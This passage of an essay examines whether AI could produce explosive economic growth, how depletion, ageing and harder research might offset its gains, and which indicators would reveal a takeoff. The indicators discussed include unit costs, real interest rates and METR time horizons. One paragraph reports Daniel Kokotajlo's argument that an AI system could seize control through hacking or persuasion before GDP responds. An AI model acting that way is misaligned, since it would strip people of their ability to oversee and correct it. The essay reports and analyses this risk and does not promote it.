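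Cunningham and colleagues study a similar race inside AI laboratories, asking when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more staff or computing power. They calculate that each one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent, and the figure has been rising. If research effort brought a fifth less progress than they assume, the requirement would rise to about 19 per cent. Even if AI met it, the rest of the economy might not speed up, because AI could get much better at improving software for training AI models without getting better at other kinds of work.

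### When an essential resource runs out

In the 1970s, growth theorists studied how finite resources limit production. Dasgupta and Heal (1974), in *The Optimal Depletion of Exhaustible Resources*, show that the limit depends on how easily machinery can replace the resource. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, the economy can eventually do without the resource. If it is below 1, each tonne of the resource can support only so much output, however many machines there are, so a finite stock allows only a finite amount of production over all time unless better technology raises the limit. At exactly 1, production is impossible without the resource, but a dwindling supply can support steady output if the stock of machinery grows fast enough.

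Stiglitz (1974), in *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources*, adds steady technical progress to the case where the elasticity is 1. Consumption per head can then be sustained for ever if

*rate of technical progress ≥ resource's share of income × population growth*

With a resource share of 5 per cent and population growth of 1 per cent, technical progress of 0.05 per cent a year is enough. In this model, the shrinking use of the resource is a constant drag on growth, which would be small today.

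The drag would be much larger if AI replaced labour. In the table below, technical progress is 1 per cent a year and the population is constant. In the economy with human workers, 35 per cent of income goes to machinery. In the automated economy, all income except the resource's share goes to machines and AI workers. Long-run growth in the automated economy equals the rate of technical progress divided by the resource's share of income, minus the yearly percentage fall in resource use.

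| Resource's share of income | Growth with human workers: resource use steady | Resource use falls 2% a year | Growth with full automation: resource use steady | Resource use falls 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 20% | 18% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 10% | 8% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 5% | 3% |

In the automated economy, the resource is the only input that companies can't multiply, so it limits growth as labour does now. A resource share of 20 per cent would be enough to keep growth in single digits.

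If research responds to rising output, technical progress doesn't stay at 1 per cent. A fixed resource then stops the acceleration only if its share is above 32 per cent, because *m* is 1 minus that share. Few economies spend close to that much on raw materials, but with an elasticity below 1, the share rises as the resource becomes scarcer relative to everything else. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and the resource has a fixed supply and a starting share of 5 per cent. By the time the stock of machines and AI workers had grown ninefold, output would be about six times as large, even without better technology, and the resource's share would have passed 32 per cent. Without technical progress, output could never grow more than 20-fold. Still, a 20-fold increase takes eleven years at 30 per cent a year, so such a resource might end a growth explosion without preventing it.

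Erdil and Besiroglu looked for a resource of this kind and didn't find a convincing one. World energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, and built-up areas cover only about 1.5 per cent of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow at least a hundredfold within these limits, and think it unlikely (10 to 33 per cent) that such inputs would prevent explosive growth.

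Those limits apply to the total quantity, but the evidence from mines and oil fields concerns the cost of the next tonne or barrel, which can rise long before the world reaches any physical limit. How much it would rise depends on how easily companies could switch to substitutes such as solar power and recycled metal at a pace no economy has ever attempted. The elasticity of substitution measures this ease of switching, but its value in such an economy is unknown.

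### The dispute over weak links

Tasks that only people can do may limit growth in the same way as a scarce resource. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, which use an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks, growth at the private business pace rises from 2.0 per cent to only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and income per head in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. At the computer industry pace, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks. A real economy can't have infinite income, so the result means growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it.

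Part of the slow acceleration in the first simulation may occur because a drag on growth fades. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at their tasks by 0.5 per cent a year, which, given their historical estimates, implies that "other" productivity fell by 0.6 per cent a year. Worsening conditions are one possible cause, but the assumed 0.5 per cent could also be too high. In the simulation, this decline gradually fades to zero. If it had ended by 2075, its end could account for the whole half-point rise in growth. If the decline continued instead, it could hide the effect of faster automation.

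Critics of weak-link models accept that bottlenecks exist but think that economists exaggerate them, and that AI will remove them faster than earlier machines did. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States, well above 0.3. But this is different from the elasticity between tasks. When wages rise, firms can hand whole tasks over to machines, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks are.

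A stronger reply is that workers move to the tasks AI can't do. If AI does an unlimited amount of nine tenths of all tasks, the increase in output depends on what happens to the workers and equipment that used to do them.

| Elasticity between tasks | They are not redeployed | They all move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |

If everyone moves, even the lower elasticity allows growth of 30 per cent a year for more than twelve years. Both columns are extremes, because many office workers could retrain as carers or electricians, but probably not all of them and not within a year or two.

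Erdil and Besiroglu also point out that weak links should make growth slow at first, even if an explosion is coming. When AI automates a constant share of tasks each year, most of the gain arrives near the end, as the last bottlenecks disappear. Jones and Tonetti's simulation of the computer industry follows the same pattern. Early growth figures therefore can't settle the dispute.

The critics' remaining argument is that history may be a poor guide, because AI could in principle learn any task, whereas a combine harvester can only harvest. If so, the many tasks that machines have been slow to take over might be automated quickly. Potlogea and Ho find that making bottlenecks in GATE much stronger than the default usually doesn't prevent large accelerations. Their case is weakest on physical work, because GATE doesn't model robotics separately. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that general-purpose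 robots could be slow to arrive, but think 30 to 40 years is about the longest plausible gap between AI's first large economic effects and full automation. Jones also thinks an acceleration is quite possible, so the two sides disagree mainly about how long the last tasks will take to automate.

### What the forecasts include

Few of the well-known forecasts take account of all the main kinds of worsening. The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues account for research becoming harder. Because new ideas take decades to have their full effect, technology in the extreme scenario is only 0.6 per cent better in 2030 than it would have been without AI. Almost all the gain in GDP comes from AI doing existing work. The model can't produce an unlimited explosion, and it leaves out advances in robotics. According to Anthropic's guide to the scenarios, *What will our economic future look like?*, the extreme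 scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves, and more than one outside reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth and that AI's capabilities are already advancing explosively. But they consider growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and Moll has bet against US growth per head reaching 15 per cent by 2033. They think 4 to 5 per cent is more reasonable. That would roughly double income in 15 years, while growth of 16.6 per cent would raise it tenfold.

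Their case is that double-digit growth requires several conditions at once:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of on goods that still need human work or scarce physical inputs.
- Buyers exist for the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- Automated research makes technology grow explosively.

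If each condition had an independent 70 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only 17 per cent. But the chances are probably linked. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that if AI becomes very good at solving problems, it will help overcome several obstacles at once, so multiplying separate probabilities gives too low an answer. Growth could also exceed 10 per cent for a while without an explosion in technology, if AI replaced enough labour quickly. Moll and Imas's argument is more persuasive about the next decade than about what is eventually possible, and they make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

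Most economists expect even less. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Chicago Fed and the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the public. The median forecast in each group was US growth of 2.5 per cent a year. In a scenario where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the experts expected growth of around 4 per cent, and the economists among them expected 3.5 per cent. Disagreement about long-run outcomes came mainly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from how fast people thought AI would improve.

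Some respondents gave ageing and infrastructure bottlenecks as reasons for caution. In the rapid scenario, the experts expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050, and attributed about half the fall to AI. The other half reduces the labour supply by roughly 0.25 per cent a year, which is too little to explain why they expected 4 per cent growth rather than 30 per cent.

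| Forecast | Depletion | Ageing | Harder research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu: about even odds of explosive growth this century if AI can do most work | Limits on land and energy, but no rising extraction costs | No | Yes |
| *GATE*: growth above 20% with 30% of tasks automated | A fixed natural resource that doesn't run down | Only through the assumed growth of the workforce | For chips and AI software only |
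| Jones and Tonetti: 2.5% growth by 2075, or an explosion around 2060 | No | No, population grows 1% a year | Yes |
| Korinek and colleagues: GDP 1.6, 8.3 or 32% above a no-AI path in 2030 | No | Slow growth of the labour force, but no loss of output per hour | Yes, with little effect by 2030 |
| Moll and Imas: 4–5% more reasonable than 10% or more | Scarce physical inputs, without an estimate | Not among their five conditions | As a possible obstacle, without an estimate |
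| Karger and colleagues: 2.5%, or about 4% with rapid AI progress | Left to respondents | Left to respondents, some of whom cited it | Left to respondents |

None of the models in the table has extraction costs that rise as output grows. This omission matters little for a forecast of 2.5 per cent growth, because the trend already reflects any past depletion. It matters more for the explosive forecasts, in which the world would use materials far faster than it ever has.

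### What a history of offsetting implies

If technology has been offsetting worsening conditions for 150 years, the underlying rate of progress has been faster than the 2 per cent a year by which American incomes grew. If AI doubled that underlying rate, the effect on observed growth would depend on how conditions responded.

| Past growth of 2% consisted of | Growth after AI doubles underlying progress |
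|---|---|
| 2 points of progress and no worsening | 4% |
| 3.5 points of progress minus 1.5 of worsening, which stays at 1.5 | 5.5% |
| 3.5 points of progress minus 1.5 of worsening, which doubles too | 4% |

An optimist can point to the middle row, where progress was stronger than it looked, so a given percentage boost to it would raise growth by more than a forecaster would expect from GDP alone. A pessimist can answer that earlier inventions only kept growth at 2 per cent, and that AI may do the same. Historical growth is 2 per cent in every row, so it is compatible with both views.

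Ageing does not depend on how fast technology advances, as in the middle row. Research gets harder largely because of past discoveries, and resources run down largely because of past extraction, so faster progress would bring both forward. For the United States, where harder research probably matters more than depletion, the bottom row seems the safer assumption as long as AI mostly speeds up what people already do. That row is a poor guide to an economy in which AI replaces nearly all labour, because human labour was the scarce input throughout those 150 years.

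## Which indicators would reveal an AI takeoff

A takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities, and perhaps output, grow far faster than they have historically. Once output is growing explosively, worsening conditions that steadily subtract two percentage points from growth would delay detection of the takeoff by only a few months. They matter much more at the start, when AI adds only a point or two to growth and they can cancel all of it.

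### Takeoff defined by output

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* classifies takeoffs by duration as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) or slow (decades or centuries). The research group AI Impacts notes that the criteria for when a takeoff has happened are usually ambiguous. It quotes a test by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that anyone could check against economic statistics. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent.

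A takeoff that is slow by this test could still feel abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* discusses a simple case in which AI does the same work as people, so total output is human output plus AI output. AI output triples every year, and in the table, human output is assumed to stay at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
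| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

In a borderline case, output almost doubles in four years and then doubles in the fifth. If human output also grew 2 per cent a year, total output would fully double in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff would count as slow, even though growth rises from 7 to 100 per cent in three years. If worsening conditions cancelled that 2 per cent, the takeoff would count as fast. Offsetting can therefore change the result in a borderline case. It would not do so if AI output grew tenfold a year, because total output would rise by only about an eighth in the four years before its first one-year doubling.

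### Why GDP may move too late

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that GDP is a poor guide to AI timelines. He is mainly concerned with a "point of no return", after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. GDP growth speeds up only after companies have turned AI's abilities into products and customers have adopted them, but an AI system could seize control by hacking or persuasion before then.

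Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, but world growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. He accepts that one analogy proves little and that the point of no return could also come years after growth accelerates. He says Christiano still expects growth to accelerate first, because companies will be able to develop and sell AI products quickly, before much better systems arrive. So far AI's abilities have advanced much faster than output, which supports Kokotajlo's view of the delay but doesn't settle whether the point of no return would come before growth accelerates.

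GDP may be flat whether AI's gains are delayed or offset by worsening conditions, but only in the case of an offset would AI users already have lower costs than similar non-users.

GDP is also a poor measure of how far AI has advanced. Because of weak links, making half of what people buy ten thousand times cheaper may raise output only slightly more than making it ten times cheaper. In an interview with Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell also argues that real GDP is not a quantity, and that new goods can reverse the relation between wealth and willingness to give up consumption for safety.

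Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, defines takeoff by capability instead, as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Slow adoption doesn't affect this measure, but no statistical office collects it, and researchers disagree widely about how many tasks AI can do now.

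### A bet on 15 per cent growth

In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and four other people agreed terms for a bet on the US economy, set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The fast-growth side wins if real GDP per head in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 per cent above the highest level it had reached in any quarter up to one year earlier.

| Fast-growth side | Stake | Opponent | Stake |
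|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The bet uses the Bureau of Economic Analysis's official quarterly series, and the stakes rise with consumer prices. The fast-growth side wins as soon as the bureau publishes a qualifying quarter. If a release shows growth between 14.5 and 15.5 per cent, the bureau's third estimate for that quarter decides the result. If no quarter has qualified when the bureau publishes its first estimate for the end of 2033, Moll and Ho win, and later revisions don't change the result. The population figure includes only people, even if official statistics someday count AI systems. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give the money to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

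Measuring growth from the previous peak excludes recoveries from recessions. If GDP per head fell from 100 to 87 and rose to 102 a year later, it would have grown 17 per cent in a year but would be only 2 per cent above its previous peak.

At odds of four to one, the fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20 per cent. That figure isn't a consensus forecast, and Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll. People would also be much richer after explosive growth, so they might value the winnings less and want better odds. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) later gave Moll's stake as $80,000 against $20,000 and named other participants. It may describe additions to the original bet, since the odds are the same.

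The bet's threshold is so high that today's drag from ageing or depletion would hardly affect the outcome. But the bet is no use as an early warning. If AI added 6 percentage points to annual growth and newly worsening conditions subtracted 3, Moll and Ho would win, just as they would if AI added nothing.

Other bets try to avoid relying on official GDP. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a bet on whether either world output or world primary energy use will exceed 130 per cent of its previous yearly peak by the start of 2043. Energy use could reveal an industrial boom missing from the output figures, though it also rises when mines have to grind poorer ore. Caplan agreed in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* to judge world output "conceptually, as opposed to officially". That would allow for statisticians' mistakes, but even perfectly measured output would stay flat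 if AI only offset worsening conditions.

### Where each kind of worsening hides gains

| Worsening | Effect on common statistics | Where a gain from AI could still appear |
|---|---|---|
| Depletion | Lowers output and TFP | Unit cost at constant resource quality |
| Ageing | Lowers GDP and GDP per head, but largely spares output per hour if its main effect is fewer workers | Output per hour |
| Harder research | Lowers technology growth per researcher | Cost of research tasks of fixed difficulty |
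| More crime and other threats | Can raise GDP through defensive spending without raising welfare | Losses plus the cost of protection, for a given number of attacks |

The entry for ageing is the least certain, because Maestas and colleagues found that ageing also lowers output per hour. If they are right, output per hour shows only part of the gain from AI, and researchers also need to compare places that are ageing at the same rate.

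### Adjusting costs and inputs

Unit cost at constant resource quality is the most direct indicator of an offsetting gain in a mine or oil field. Analysts estimate how much the decline in ore quality raised unit cost and subtract that from the recorded change. They also have to remove the effects of changes in wages and fuel prices. Like adjusted TFP, the result includes every improvement in methods, not just AI.

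Analysts can avoid the problem of prices by counting inputs per unit of adjusted output. In a nursing home, for example, they could count staff hours per day of care for residents with similar needs. Counting a single input can mislead. Driverless trucks, for instance, reduce drivers' hours but require sensors and control-room staff. Adding up all the inputs, weighted by their cost shares, solves this and amounts to calculating total factor productivity (TFP) with adjusted output. Neither measure includes the value of entirely new products.

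Both measures depend on a good estimate of how much conditions have worsened. In the hypothetical mine below, a 1 per cent fall in ore grade raises unit cost by 0.7 per cent, but an analyst assumes the increase is 1 per cent. Ore grade falls by 1 per cent a year at first and by 5 per cent a year later. Methods improve much faster in one version of the later period and at their old pace in the other.

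| Per cent a year | Early period | Later, methods improve faster | Later, methods improve at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in ore grade | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| True saving from better methods | 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Recorded change in unit cost | −0.3 | −0.3 | +2.5 |
| Analyst's estimate of the saving | 1.3 | 5.3 | 2.5 |

If methods improve faster, the mine's recorded costs do not show the acceleration, because they keep falling 0.3 per cent a year while the saving from better methods nearly quadruples. GDP can fail to show an acceleration in the whole economy in the same way. If methods improve at the old pace and only the ore changes, the analyst wrongly reports that progress has almost doubled.

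An analyst who overestimates the worsening by the same number of points every year will exaggerate progress but won't report a false acceleration. That happens when the error grows, as it does here because grades fall faster. Repeating the calculation with a low estimate of the worsening is therefore a useful check. If the analyst assumes that a 1 per cent fall in grade raises cost by only 0.5 per cent, the estimated saving rises from 0.8 to 2.8 per cent when methods do improve faster, but falls from 0.8 to zero when they don't. An acceleration that appears only under the highest estimate of the worsening is weak evidence that methods are improving faster.

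### The speed of AI research

It makes sense to publish two measures of research output per unit of effort, one that counts only people's effort and one that also counts the computing that AI agents use. AI makes each researcher look more productive on the first measure, but the second may keep falling as problems get harder, even while AI speeds up the work.

The most detailed evidence on research speed at an AI company is in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's AI capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, and AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

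Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers to produce this result:

1. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as better algorithms. If growth in computing power hasn't changed, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast. She uses a range of two to three times.
2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, or four to nine times.
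3. Faster progress uses up easy improvements sooner, so the gain in labour must now be larger still, perhaps about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain, which fits Cotra's estimate. However, people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them, and her estimate is sensitive to the assumption that labour and computing matter equally.

In her last step, she describes an offset within AI research. The number of human researchers is growing at about its old rate, so AI's help has to keep increasing just to maintain the doubled pace. If its help stayed at tenfold, progress would slow again as the remaining problems got harder. Someone who saw progress return to its old rate might conclude that AI had stopped contributing, even though researchers would be far slower without it.

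METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check the result.

Other laboratories publish counts of activity, which are easier to collect but less informative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that its researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments, but warns that overall progress will probably speed up less than these figures. Tadepalli notes that there is no agreed measure of how far AI has automated research. In his simulations, AI progress accelerates without more researchers or computing power in 49 per cent of cases. That share rises from zero in the fifth of cases where AI's efficiency improves slowest to 85 per cent in the fifth where it improves fastest.

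Estimates of efficiency growth differ by about a factor of ten, so better data on it would be especially useful. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish this growth rate, along with how they divide research spending among people, data and computing, and the share of technical advances that AI produces.

### Real interest rates

Financial markets might give an earlier warning than GDP. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders will demand a higher real interest rate (the rate after inflation). In their simplest calculation,

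*real interest rate = 1 per cent + expected growth rate*

If everyone became certain that growth would rise from 2 to 30 per cent, the real interest rate would rise from 3 to 31 per cent, with the extra percentage point reflecting people's preference for having things sooner. In the data that Chow and colleagues discuss, the real rate never exceeded 5 per cent. They also expect real rates to rise if people fear that AI could cause human extinction, since savings are worth less to someone who might not live to spend them. A high rate could therefore reflect fear of extinction as well as expectations of faster growth.

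The signal is much weaker if investors are unsure. Suppose they expect growth of 2 per cent a year over the coming decade, but see a 20 per cent chance that it will be 30 per cent a year in the last three years. Under the same assumptions, the ten-year real rate would rise from 3 per cent to only a little over 4 per cent. Government borrowing or a boom in data-centre construction could raise it by as much.

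Interest rates also can't reveal an offsetting gain. If investors expect AI to keep growth at 2 per cent instead of letting it fall to 1 per cent, the formula still gives a rate of 3 per cent. Low real rates suggest that investors don't expect a takeoff soon, but they don't show that AI is contributing little.

### Tests of what AI can do

The best-known capability measure is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers first time skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimate the task length at which a given AI model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to the human's working time, and the AI usually finishes much sooner.

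*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, finds that time horizons on its mainly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The trend in METR's time horizons is easier to establish than their exact level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human task times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The choice of tasks can affect the trend more than errors in the human times do. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, the estimated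 doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days.

Multiplying an AI's time horizon by the same factor can be harder when the starting horizon is longer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs require background knowledge and cooperation with other people. AI also does worse when the work calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful.

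Results from real work inside a laboratory are therefore a valuable check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that required complex code for running models.

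A success rate of 46 per cent implies a horizon of a few hours, far below METR's 27 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap when agents must succeed 80 per cent of the time, with a horizon of 26.7 hours if the benchmark trend is extended but about 12 minutes based on OpenAI's internal data. Naam infers the benchmark figure from a different index of AI capabilities, so the exact ratio is doubtful, but the gap suggests that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to how much ordinary work AI can take over.

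OpenAI's success rate can be misleading because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks that would take a person as long as the earlier ones, so the success rate could stay flat even though the agents got better. It could also rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learned which tasks to avoid.

Measures of AI capability can detect progress before it affects the economy, and resource depletion and population ageing don't distort them. But these measures can't show whether companies use AI well enough to cut costs, so they are more useful for warning of a takeoff than for measuring gains that offset worsening conditions.

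### A small set of series to follow

Four series would test the offset explanation in a given sector. None of them requires a forecast of GDP.

| Series | Reading that fits an offset | Reading that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the work, measured independently of productivity | Rising | Flat or falling |
| Unit costs at AI users compared with similar non-users | AI users' costs fall further below those of non-users | No difference after several years of heavy use |
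| Inputs per unit of adjusted output, under low and high estimates of worsening | Falling faster than before AI under both estimates | Falling no faster than before AI, or only under the high estimate |
| Total cost, including AI, of research tasks of fixed difficulty | Falling while overall progress is steady | Unchanged |

The first series could be an ore-yield index for mines or attempted frauds per million payments for banks. The last series applies only to research. A laboratory could keep a sample of tasks from 2024 that are not in its models' training data and give them each year to new staff with current AI tools.

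Suppose conditions have been raising a sector's costs by 3 per cent a year, recorded costs have been flat for four years, and AI users' costs are 1 per cent below those of comparable non-users. AI then accounts for at most about 0.25 of the 3 percentage points offset each year, even if every firm uses it, and other improvements must account for the rest.

Capability tests and long-term real interest rates are also worth following for warnings of a takeoff, alongside these series. If capabilities rise quickly but AI users gain no cost advantage, the most likely explanation is slow or shallow adoption, in line with Moll and Imas's prediction that AI will affect growth with "long and variable lags". If AI users' advantage grows every year and the cost of fixed research tasks falls rapidly while GDP growth stays at 2 per cent, an early takeoff may be under way, with worsening conditions offsetting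 its effect on growth.
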